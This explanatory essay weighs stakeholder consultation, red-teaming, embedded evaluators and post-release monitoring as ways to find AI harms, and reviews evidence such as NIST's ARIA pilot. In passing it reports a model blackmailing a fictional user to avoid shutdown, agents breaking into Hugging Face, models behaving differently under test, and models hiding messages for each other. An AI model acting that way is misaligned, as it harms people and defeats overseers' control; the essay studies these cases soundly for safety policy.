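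The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, includes a procedure for consulting stakeholders in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The document is voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies that want to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A company using HUDERIA for the health chatbot would normally begin with a context analysis, describing the chatbot's purpose and data, listing the people it might affect and making a first estimate of the possible harms. It would also consider whether AI suits the problem and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The company can stop there if the risks are negligible, or it may decide to consult if they are serious. In this order, the company forms a view on whether to build the chatbot before it asks anyone outside the company, although HUDERIA allows teams to rearrange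 the steps.

The team first identifies the people the system could affect. The guidance gives particular weight to those who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system. For the chatbot, they could include people with chronic illnesses and patients who speak its main language poorly. The team then considers how its members' backgrounds limit what they notice. A team of healthy young engineers, for example, might bring in someone who has lived with a long illness.

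Next, the team sets an aim. To discover unknown harms, it needs open questions and people with varied experience, but a comparison may be enough if it only has to choose between two privacy settings. HUDERIA grew out of *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The proposal's planning template included the question of how stakeholders would be able to influence the process and its outcomes. An honest answer would show where a company's engagement falls on Arnstein's ladder.

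The choice of method depends on the aim, budget, time available and participants' needs. For example, a company consulting patients might interview people in clinics, because an online vote would miss those without a smartphone. HUDERIA advises organisers to make the process accessible and to help disadvantaged groups take part.

The company then carries out and documents the consultation. Where appropriate, it should publish the findings and its plan for dealing with them, and it should make someone responsible for each measure. HUDERIA's description of the process doesn't prescribe a format for the record. A useful record would show who raised each concern and what the company did about it, because otherwise nobody could trace a change in the chatbot to the consultation.

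The team uses the responses to assess risks. Suppose patients ask who can read the chatbot's logs. The team considers how serious the harm from a leak would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, how far the company could undo it, and how likely it is. A leak might be unlikely, but if one revealed a patient's illness to their employer, the harm would be hard to reverse. To reduce the risk, the company might stop storing messages by default.

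According to the OECD's description of HUDERIA, the company is then supposed to review the assessment regularly as the system and its surroundings change. For example, if the company later sold the chatbot to an insurer, the original consultation would no longer cover everyone at risk.

HUDERIA is flexible enough for both a small clinic and a large company to use, but it leaves the main choices to the team that wants to build the system. A company can decide that it doesn't need a consultation. When the Council published the guidance in April 2026, it had not yet developed detailed questions for choosing stakeholders or examples of suitable methods.

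### How organisations consult in practice

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80 projects. They could influence the model itself in only eight, for instance by helping to set the score at which it would flag a case. Counted separately, eight projects involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose. None of the projects let participants reject AI as the solution. The sample partly explains this, since a project stopped by its participants would be unlikely to produce a paper on designing an AI system.

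Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only six projects relied on established relationships with a community to help choose participants, and only three involved community members throughout. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values, 57 did so just once. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing.

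Commercial developers consult a similarly narrow range of people. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared official guidance with company practice, using 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to redistribute decision-making power. But only 11% of the practitioners gave "to assign agency to the people impacted" as a reason for involving stakeholders, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs.

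The survey also found that practitioners involved users more often than other people their systems affected. 58% had involved typical users. 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved them. Practitioners who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to consult that group. Most consultation came late, through prototype tests (42%) or usability tests (41%). None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with users or other affected people.

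These percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers used screening questions and relied on what people said about their own experience. But the same respondents reported both whom their systems affected and whom they had involved, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different samples.

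Less is known about the largest AI companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs and three outside specialists. Interviewees most often mentioned asking outside experts, rather than members of the public, for feedback on a product's design or usability. Most couldn't fully describe what their own company did. Many of them were interested in public participation, so they were more likely than their colleagues to know of any projects. Groves and colleagues conclude that there was probably little to report, though confidentiality may also have limited what people said. The sample is small, and the interviews are now nearly four years old.

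The interviewees said that consultation takes money and time, that often no team is responsible for it, and that companies see little benefit in publishing what they learn. They also said that some managers want a particular result, and one recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Eight of the ten practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw potential conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell it. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about possible damage to the company's reputation.

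Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found that people most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or govern it, rather than develop or train the model. This appears more favourable than the earlier results of Delgado and colleagues, who found much less influence over a system's purpose. The difference may come from the selection rules. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions and excluded user testing that gave them no influence. He also concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work and searched mainly in English and German. His catalogue therefore shows what organisations do when they give participants a say, but not how often they do so.

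### Why general-purpose models are harder to consult on

The company behind a health chatbot can identify its likely users, show them a sample conversation and ask what worries them. The developer of the general-purpose model the chatbot runs on can't do the same for everyone the model might affect, because other companies may use the model to mark essays, screen job applicants or write software, and some of its uses won't exist until after release.

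*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting limit a "participatory ceiling", meaning that communities cannot meaningfully shape a model that its developer intends for almost every purpose. This is partly because it is hard to decide whom to invite and what to ask them, and partly because the developer usually has no direct responsibility to any of the communities involved. The paper bases its argument on a review of selected examples rather than an experiment, so it identifies obstacles without proving that no consultation could overcome them.

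One person whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said their company had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't think it had any useful effect. Interviewees on product teams found consultation easier because participants could picture what the system would do.

Developers can instead ask the public about general rules of behaviour. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had about 1,000 American adults vote on principles for a chatbot. But people can agree on a principle such as being respectful and still disagree about how to apply it. When a patient asks how long they have left, one person may think a direct answer is respectful and another may find it cruel. Suresh and colleagues add that participants can't easily see how their votes affect the model, because the training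 process in between is complicated.

Many developers also pay people to compare pairs of replies, then train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. This gives the model a lot of human input, but the developer decides what the raters should look for, and each rater can usually only rank the replies. Suresh and colleagues class this kind of feedback as the weakest form of participation in their framework.

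Their alternative is to consult people closer to where they will encounter the system. Organisations in one field, such as reproductive health, could first agree on shared rules, data and technical tools. Patients could then help design a particular fertility chatbot without settling every question from the beginning, and other clinics could reuse the shared work. This makes consultation more manageable, but the developer still controls the underlying model. Patients could help decide when the chatbot should refer someone to a doctor, but they could not choose the model's training data, and the chatbot could still inherit the model's biases.

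## Four views of what these practices are worth

The people who run these exercises and the people who study them disagree about what they achieve, though few writers hold only one of the four views described here. Many developers and government institutes believe that skilled testers find failures that nothing else would catch. Some academics believe that the exercises mostly reassure the public. Others, including the head of Anthropic, think the methods work, but only when outsiders have real access and some power. Some researchers would move more of the effort to after release.

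### Skilled testers find what fixed tests miss

People can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, so nobody can list in advance every request that might produce a harmful reply. A fixed test covers only the failures its designers thought of, whereas skilled testers can follow up on an unexpected reply. Microsoft's red team gives similar reasons for saying that benchmarks can't replace red-teaming.

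Outsiders' specialised knowledge and different perspective also help them think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Engineers who have spent a year building the health chatbot share assumptions about how patients will use it, but a newcomer may not have those assumptions.

If testers find failures that nobody else would, a developer should want to know about them before deciding whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the release decision. The Observer opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI models with new drugs, which must pass safety tests before they reach pharmacies. The comparison makes current practice look better than it is, because a drug company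 cannot approve its own drug, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether a model is ready.

Red-teaming before release has wide support. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that labs trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Feffer and colleagues are among the sharpest critics of red-teaming, but they report that in all six exercises they reviewed, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

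Some critics doubt that a failure in a test is good evidence of how the released product will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. In July 2025, UK AISI criticised many "scheming evaluations", which test whether a model secretly works against its developer or users. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that the institute found many of them relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. UK AISI itself tests models before release, so it was objecting to a lack of rigour rather than to testing.

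In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. The researchers had set out to provoke blackmail and closed off the model's other options one at a time. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risk looks like. But deciding whether to release a model also requires an estimate of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, which an experiment designed to produce that behaviour cannot provide.

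The argument for releasing a model has also become harder to make. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* said developers had relied on the reasoning that a model is safe to release if it can't do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR explained that once models can do such things, developers have to show that their countermeasures would prevent harm. Testers' skill then matters more, because they have to get past the safeguards, not just measure what the model can do. But their failure to do so is weaker evidence of safety, since the next attacker may be better.

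### The exercises mostly reassure

Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming risks becoming "security theater", a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Their first reason is that the term is vague. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times without specifying which harms testers should look for, who should take part or how they should report their findings. In the six exercises and 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, people used the term for work with different aims, targets and methods. A company can therefore truthfully say it has red-teamed a model while telling the public very little.

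The developer usually also controls the exercise. An in-house team may never recommend cancelling a release, because that would conflict with its employer's interests. Outside testers may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to enforce it. The public cannot easily check what developers did in response, because developers have no reporting standard to meet and often describe their fixes vaguely. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without saying what testers found or what it fixed. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and mainly object to treating it as an answer to every regulatory concern.

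Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that even an honest exercise can't show that a system is safe, because testers assess only the interactions they try. Red-teaming also suits some harms better than others. Everyone can agree that the health chatbot failed if testers get it to reveal a credit card number, but if they think it treats two groups of patients unfairly, people may disagree about what fairness requires. Feffer and colleagues use the term "dissentive" for harms that people define or rank differently. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive harms, while 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would find acceptable, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues object that this imbalance draws attention away from the clearer dangers.

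More testing would not close the gap. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare a language model with ordinary software. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so 30 independent decisions produce more than a billion routes. Testers can try only some of them, and they can infer that the rest work only by making an unverifiable assumption about how errors are distributed. Predicting a model's replies to untried requests poses the same problem. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the routines built around testing, rather than the test evidence itself, led the public to accept companies' safety claims.

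For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They object that this form of consultation lets people evaluate systems that companies have already built, but not shape systems still in development. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". On this view, a company that invites volunteers to attack a finished chatbot gets useful work from them without giving up any control. Singh and colleagues also credit the events with teaching people how these models fail.

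In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the best answer to the charge of vagueness. He was writing about companies' commitments to adopt particular safeguards if their models become dangerous enough, but the argument also fits red-teaming. He argues that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should try rough versions of safety practices now and revise them as problems appear, much as they do with their products. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve open questions. By that standard, a vague exercise is harder to excuse now than it was in 2023.

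This doesn't answer the complaint about control, because outsiders can't judge whether a practice has improved unless the company shows them what changed. Feffer and colleagues don't want red-teaming to stop. They drafted questions for organisers, such as what would count as success and who is responsible for repairs, and they call these questions a starting point.

### Outsiders need access, legal protection and a say over release

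If developers' control is the problem, one remedy is to strengthen the position of outsiders. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal by 34 authors to help researchers who have no contract with the developer. A flaw in one model often exists in similar ones, so a single report could help many companies. But a company's terms of service may forbid methods that researchers need, such as automated data collection. People who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell, and many say nothing or tell only one developer.

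Under the proposal, companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. They would pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. Researchers would explain how to reproduce each flaw on a standard form, and a coordination centre would pass the report to everyone affected.

Legal protection mainly helps people who test products they can already reach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outside testers also need to work inside the company before a model is finished. Some of the most serious losses of control may occur while staff use the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo points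 to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive also called on every leading developer to host embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can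 examine that material and publish their conclusions.

Access alone would still leave the release decision with the developer. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his proposals would let the government block models it considers unsafe after independent tests. An outsider who found a serious danger would then no longer have to rely on the company to act on it.

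Many critics of voluntary access agree with these aims but think the current arrangements fall far short of them. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, had described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called for formal arrangements and commitments on access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent nor large enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it accepts free use of developers' models, though not cash. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can remove the evaluators, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. This last objection matters most for decisions about release, because evaluators who fear losing access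 have a reason to soften their findings.

The terms Anthropic announced in October partly address this. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publish its analyses without an Anthropic veto. The company can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive. But the terms don't give METR a vote on what Anthropic releases.

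Other arrangements raise harder questions about independence and access. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who depend on it financially, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Apollo supports embedding but concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

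Legislation could settle who has the final say, but critics doubt that the industry wants such legislation. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the one federal bill the company had backed did none of what Amodei's essay describes. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing and audits but sees nothing yet that would give them "teeth".

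Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project question whether the methods are sound. They argue, Common Dreams reports, that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They say giving outsiders more authority could therefore let companies continue as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". An imperfect test that stops some dangerous models is worth having only if passing it doesn't make companies and regulators less careful about the dangerous models it misses.

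### Many harms appear only in use

Friedler and colleagues think red-teaming works well for finding specific technical weaknesses but cannot effectively assess the harms that arise when people use AI in everyday life. For example, a lonely patient might talk to the health chatbot every night for a year and stop seeing friends. A tester who checks individual replies could miss this harm because each reply is sensible. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact.

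Even a fault that a tester could recognise at once may be too rare to appear in testing but still occur every day after release. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. A team that holds 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If patients hold a million conversations a day, about ten a day will go wrong. Skilled testers have a better chance when they know where to look, but failures they didn't think to look for will still occur after release.

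This is an argument for releasing a system to a small group first, monitoring how people use it and collecting reports of harm before expanding access. Longpre and Appel add that developers who don't receive regular reports from users will miss important flaws and take longer to fix others. Majumdar and colleagues want monitoring in addition to red-teaming. They would also start red-teaming earlier, when a team is still deciding whether it needs AI at all, and involve managers, lawyers and other non-technical staff.

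The main objection is that monitoring detects some harms too late, such as when a model helps someone build a weapon. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training.

Another difficulty is that Observer's recommendation, that companies keep advancing the technology but slow its wide release, works only if the serious danger begins at release. Apollo's argument about internal use and the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a developer, suggest that the danger can begin earlier.

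Monitoring also misses some harms. A patient who follows bad advice may never connect it with a later illness, so nobody reports the harm. To find such cases, the company might have to read the private conversations that the patients' group wanted it to protect. Staged release exposes fewer people to an unknown harm, but the first users still bear the risk.

### Where the views meet and where they part

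These views are largely compatible. A red team can find a serious flaw that nothing else would have caught, and the company can still use the exercise mainly to reassure regulators. Friedler and colleagues want developers to combine red-teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. Longpre and Appel's reporting system could serve both researchers who want legal protection and those who expect most harms to appear after release. A company could test a model, let outsiders check the testing, release the model to a small group and then monitor it. The views conflict when the company must decide how to divide its budget or whether a result is good enough to proceed.

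Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. The case for red-teaming depends on its finding problems that would otherwise be missed, and a long list of failures isn't enough to show that. The choice of testers should also affect which faults are found. If specialists, volunteers and automated attackers all found the same ones, a company might as well use the cheapest.

A test that finds no serious problem is harder to interpret. Developers who cite it as a reason to release a system must believe that the testers would probably have found such a problem if there was one. Spelda and Stritecky doubt that any number of tests can justify that confidence. How much their doubt applies to a particular exercise depends on what the testers were looking for and how hard they tried.

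Supporters expect developers to fix faults and delay releases because of what testers find, while Feffer and colleagues worry that red-teaming will be used to reassure people whether or not anything changes. Views also differ on how independent embedded evaluators can be. Their advocates expect them to find and publish things that other testers could not, while Gyges expects social ties and the threat of removal to make them a weak check.

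Consultation may or may not change a system's design. Patients might point out a harm that the health chatbot's designers had missed and persuade them to stop storing messages. But if the company would have chosen the same design anyway, it has mainly gained a consultation to cite.

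## Does testing find harms that would otherwise have been missed?

To show that an exercise produced added findings, someone has to compare the testers' list of faults with the developer's own.

### How to prove an added finding

Suppose the company behind the health chatbot finishes its checks and records 40 faults. A second team tests the same version without seeing that record and reports 25. If 15 of those are also on the company's list, the second team has made ten added findings:

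added findings = faults the second team reports − those that the developer's other checks would also catch before release.

Faults that would have been found anyway must be subtracted from the count, but their number is hard to establish because it includes faults that later checks would have caught. If outsiders report a privacy leak in March and the company's own privacy review is due in April, the leak is an added finding only if the April review would have missed it. The comparison is clearest if both teams finish without seeing each other's results. But a company should not leave a dangerous fault unfixed while it waits, so an independent person could hold both teams' findings and pass on anything urgent.

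The organisers also have to decide when two reports describe the same fault. If the chatbot recommends overdoses of three different medicines, that could count as one fault or three. If they define a fault very narrowly, almost every report will look new, so they need to set the rule before they see the results.

Even a fair count wouldn't show that outsiders have special abilities, because any further search will probably turn up something. The company might have found the same ten faults by giving its own staff another two weeks. To separate the effect of different people from the effect of extra time, it would need to compare the outsiders with a second in-house team working the same number of hours.

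None of the best-documented exercises reports an overlap of this kind. The nearest substitute is to try several methods on the same system, as Anthropic did in 2022. Crowdworkers got harmful output from models whose protective prompt had looked effective in static tests. The static tests had missed this weakness, though other methods available to a developer might also have found it.

The evidence is weaker when a new team starts from an earlier team's list of risks and extends it. Microsoft's second group of Bing Chat testers did this, but the first group had not tested the finished product, so some of the new risks may not have existed when the first group tested. A developer's statement that outsiders discovered something is weaker still, because readers cannot see the developer's own list of risks. A count of successful attacks is the weakest evidence, because it shows that faults exist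 but not who already knew about them.

Adding up many exercises doesn't solve the problem either. Feffer and colleagues identified six in which they thought red-teaming had found what systematic methods missed, but these were too different from one another to be counted together.

### The same applications under three kinds of test

NIST came closer to a proper comparison in 2024, when it piloted its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST put through model testing, red-teaming and field testing (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

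In the three tasks, a travel planner had to avoid stating falsehoods, a TV guide had to avoid revealing plots, and a meal planner had to respect people's diets. NIST chose these mild failures to represent worse ones. For instance, a spoiler stood for private or dangerous information that a model should withhold. This made the exercise safe to open to the public, but the results may not apply to the worse failures, because developers guard weapons information far more carefully than plot spoilers.

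For model testing, an engineer usually ran a short script, with five questions about a trip to Baltimore, three about the series *Friends* and eight about a Fourth of July barbecue (NIST, 2025, report appendices). For red-teaming, volunteers tried to make the applications break their rules. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, ran this part online for any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). Field testers used the applications to plan a meal or a trip, or to find a series, until they had what they needed. NIST included them because ordinary use can show what content people encounter, how often it affects them and whom it affects.

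Annotators then read the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three of the applications, based on answers from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers and on annotations of 196 sessions.

The table gives each method's published score. Some questions differed between methods, so the table also gives each method's average score on the five questions that annotators answered under every method, calculated from NIST's scores for each question. These five questions cover topics such as basic functionality, broken rules and out-of-date information.

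| Application | Questions | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | All | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Travel planner | Five shared | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV guide | All | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| TV guide | Five shared | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | All | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Meal planner | Five shared | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The travel planner is the closest example of testing that found a problem that would otherwise have been missed. Annotators found no out-of-date information in the scripted sessions (0.0), but did find some in conversations with red-teamers (3.18) and field testers (2.81). The script had only five questions, all about one trip, so it could hardly reveal mistakes about other places. A developer that relied on this script would have missed the problem, but most developers' fixed tests are much longer and might have caught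 it.

For the TV guide, field testing produced the highest published score, but red-teaming scored highest on the shared questions. The difference comes largely from the users' own ratings, because many found the answers unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. Those complaints are useful to a developer but are not evidence of a dangerous fault. Users also missed some problems. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the guide had revealed spoilers, yet annotators gave the same conversations 3.26 for broken rules. Some users may not have recognised a spoiler for a series they hadn't seen. The annotators also counted withholding harmless information as a broken rule, which the question to users didn't cover.

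The meal planner did worst under the script. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users overlooked problems that annotators noticed, the application handled isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script did not resemble real meal planning. Overlooked problems cannot explain much of the gap, because annotators also gave the field testers' conversations a low score. Under the script, the application scored 9.00 for poor basic functionality, which suggests that it barely worked. The script may therefore have exposed a fault that people rarely encounter, or it may have been a poor test of this application.

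Trying to break the rules did not consistently lead to higher scores on the question about broken rules. Red-teaming scored 3.87 against the script's 3.00 for the travel planner and 5.40 against 5.00 for the TV guide, but 4.24 against 5.33 for the meal planner. These averages do not show how many different faults each method found. A hundred volunteers could find dozens of separate problems and still produce the same average as a script that kept finding the same one.

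The scores are also uncertain. NIST calculated no margin of error and warns against comparing the three applications with each other. It decided which answers would count towards the scores after testing ended. When asked across the pilot whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. The scores for superfluous information were almost identical for all three applications, at about 4.7 in red-teaming and 7.4 in field testing. Three different applications are unlikely to be equally long-winded, so these scores may reflect the annotators or the scale more than the applications.

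ARIA therefore shows that one method can give a reassuring result where another does not. It cannot show how many otherwise-missed harms each method found, because it compares average scores rather than lists of faults, and the scores do not reflect what the five organisations already knew. Red-teamers were asked whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned task, which might have revealed unexpected problems, but their answers did not count towards the scores. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. Anyone repeating the design could record each distinct fault and ask the developer which it already knew about.

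### Public exercises

In the best-known public exercise, more than 2,000 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Participants earned points for making a model fail at set challenges, whether or not the developer already knew about the fault. The number of successful attacks therefore doesn't show how many of the faults were new.

A smaller event in October 2024 had a better chance of checking this. Humane Intelligence held it at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme. Four companies or other owners submitted systems, including office software that generated video or answered questions about documents. The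 organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA red-teaming round and divided them into two teams. They looked for six kinds of risk from NIST's guidance on generative AI and judged whether those categories were useful.

The Decoder reports that about 40 researchers took part and found 139 new ways to break the systems, but that the results never became public, reportedly because of political pressure. In *unofficial publication* (2025), one of the testers confirms part of this account, writing that the group documented the vulnerabilities in a report that was never published. The tester notes that this was in January 2025, when the US administration changed, and leaves readers to infer the reason.

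Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the "new" attacks were new to the developers, to the published research or only to the people in the room. This could have been checked, since the owners had volunteered their systems. In *Red Teaming 2*, the same tester recalls talking to engineers from Microsoft, Meta and other developers at the event. If the two teams had attacked the same systems separately, they could also have counted the findings they had in common, but Kennedy and colleagues do not report a count. They call the results scientifically significant but do not list them.

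Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped organise these events, also argue that public exercises can correct weaknesses of in-house testing, such as teams whose members are too alike and rely on the developer's own categories of harm. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the public results with an in-house team's results on the same systems.

Singapore published more of the results from its exercise, which ran in November and December 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, worked with Humane Intelligence and partner institutes in nine countries to test four language models for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person, and more than 300 people joined online. The specialists wrote as ordinary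 users, not as attackers, in English and in regional languages.

In half a day, participants collected 1,335 biased replies, 86.1% of them after a single message. This suggests that ordinary users could encounter such replies without trying, though the percentage partly reflects the rules. The organisers had designed the scoring to encourage single-message prompts, which are easier to turn into benchmarks.

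Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for the rest. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it acknowledges that the testers' language skills played a part. The split also depends on how many prompts the testers wrote in each language. If about 70% of the prompts were in regional languages, models that failed equally often in English and regional languages would produce the same split.

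IMDA does not describe checking the results against what the developers already knew, and it remarks that many people "will not be surprised" to find cultural bias. The local details are more likely to have been new to the developers. Before the event, the specialists chose the main concerns for each country, adding caste for India and physical appearance for South Korea to nine general categories. A developer that tests mainly in English could easily overlook stereotypes about caste.

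The organisers were well placed to find out whether the challenge revealed harms that would otherwise have been missed, because each model's developer could have reported which stereotypes its own tests had already found. AI Singapore, which developed one of the models, SEA-LION, was also a partner in the challenge, and the other developers included Anthropic and Meta. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later Singapore challenge in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested applications for data leaks.

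### Discoveries credited to outside testers

Developers sometimes describe a specific fault and say that outsiders found it. This is more informative than a total number of faults, because readers can consider whether the developer was likely to have known about that fault already.

Ahmad and colleagues give several examples from OpenAI. In the most convincing one, outside testers of the company's DALL-E image generators found a category of requests that got past the existing protection against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the protection before release. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's staff had missed the gap, because the company already had a safeguard against this harm and so had a strong reason to close any gap it knew about. It is also possible that staff had found the gap but not yet fixed it.

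Red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then developed further tests of whether one model could hide a message for another to read. OpenAI probably wasn't already testing for this, since it created those tests only after the red-teamers reported the ability. But the ability was not necessarily harmful, so this example is better evidence that the testers raised a new question than that they prevented harm.

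OpenAI calls GPT-4o's unintended imitation of users' voices a "novel risk". This is plausible because the model's ability to respond directly to speech was new. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testing is especially useful when reliable benchmarks do not yet exist. However, the paper does not say whether OpenAI's staff had already noticed the behaviour, or how often outside testers reported faults the company already knew about.

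For DALL-E 3, outside testers found gaps in the handling of misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI already had policies on such material, so the kinds of harm were familiar even if the particular failures were new. For the o1 models, OpenAI asked scientists to assess how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The scientists mainly contributed their judgement, since staff without their training might not have known whether an answer was right. Ahmad and colleagues expect answers to become harder to judge as models grow more capable, because judging them will require more knowledge.

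Government testers have produced a stronger case. In 2025, CAISI's specialists tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reports that they combined vulnerabilities in the product with a known hijacking technique and could take over another user's agent in half of their attempts. The combination was apparently a surprise, and a takeover is easier to verify than a biased or offensive reply. But OpenAI's word is still the main evidence that its own security staff would not have found the combination before an attacker did.

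The same article describes OpenAI's work with UK AISI between May and August 2025 to prevent misuse of its models for biological harm. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without protections and access to internal monitoring tools. Anthropic described similar work with researchers from both governments. Such access makes it easier for testers to find something the company has missed, but a description of the access does not show that they did.

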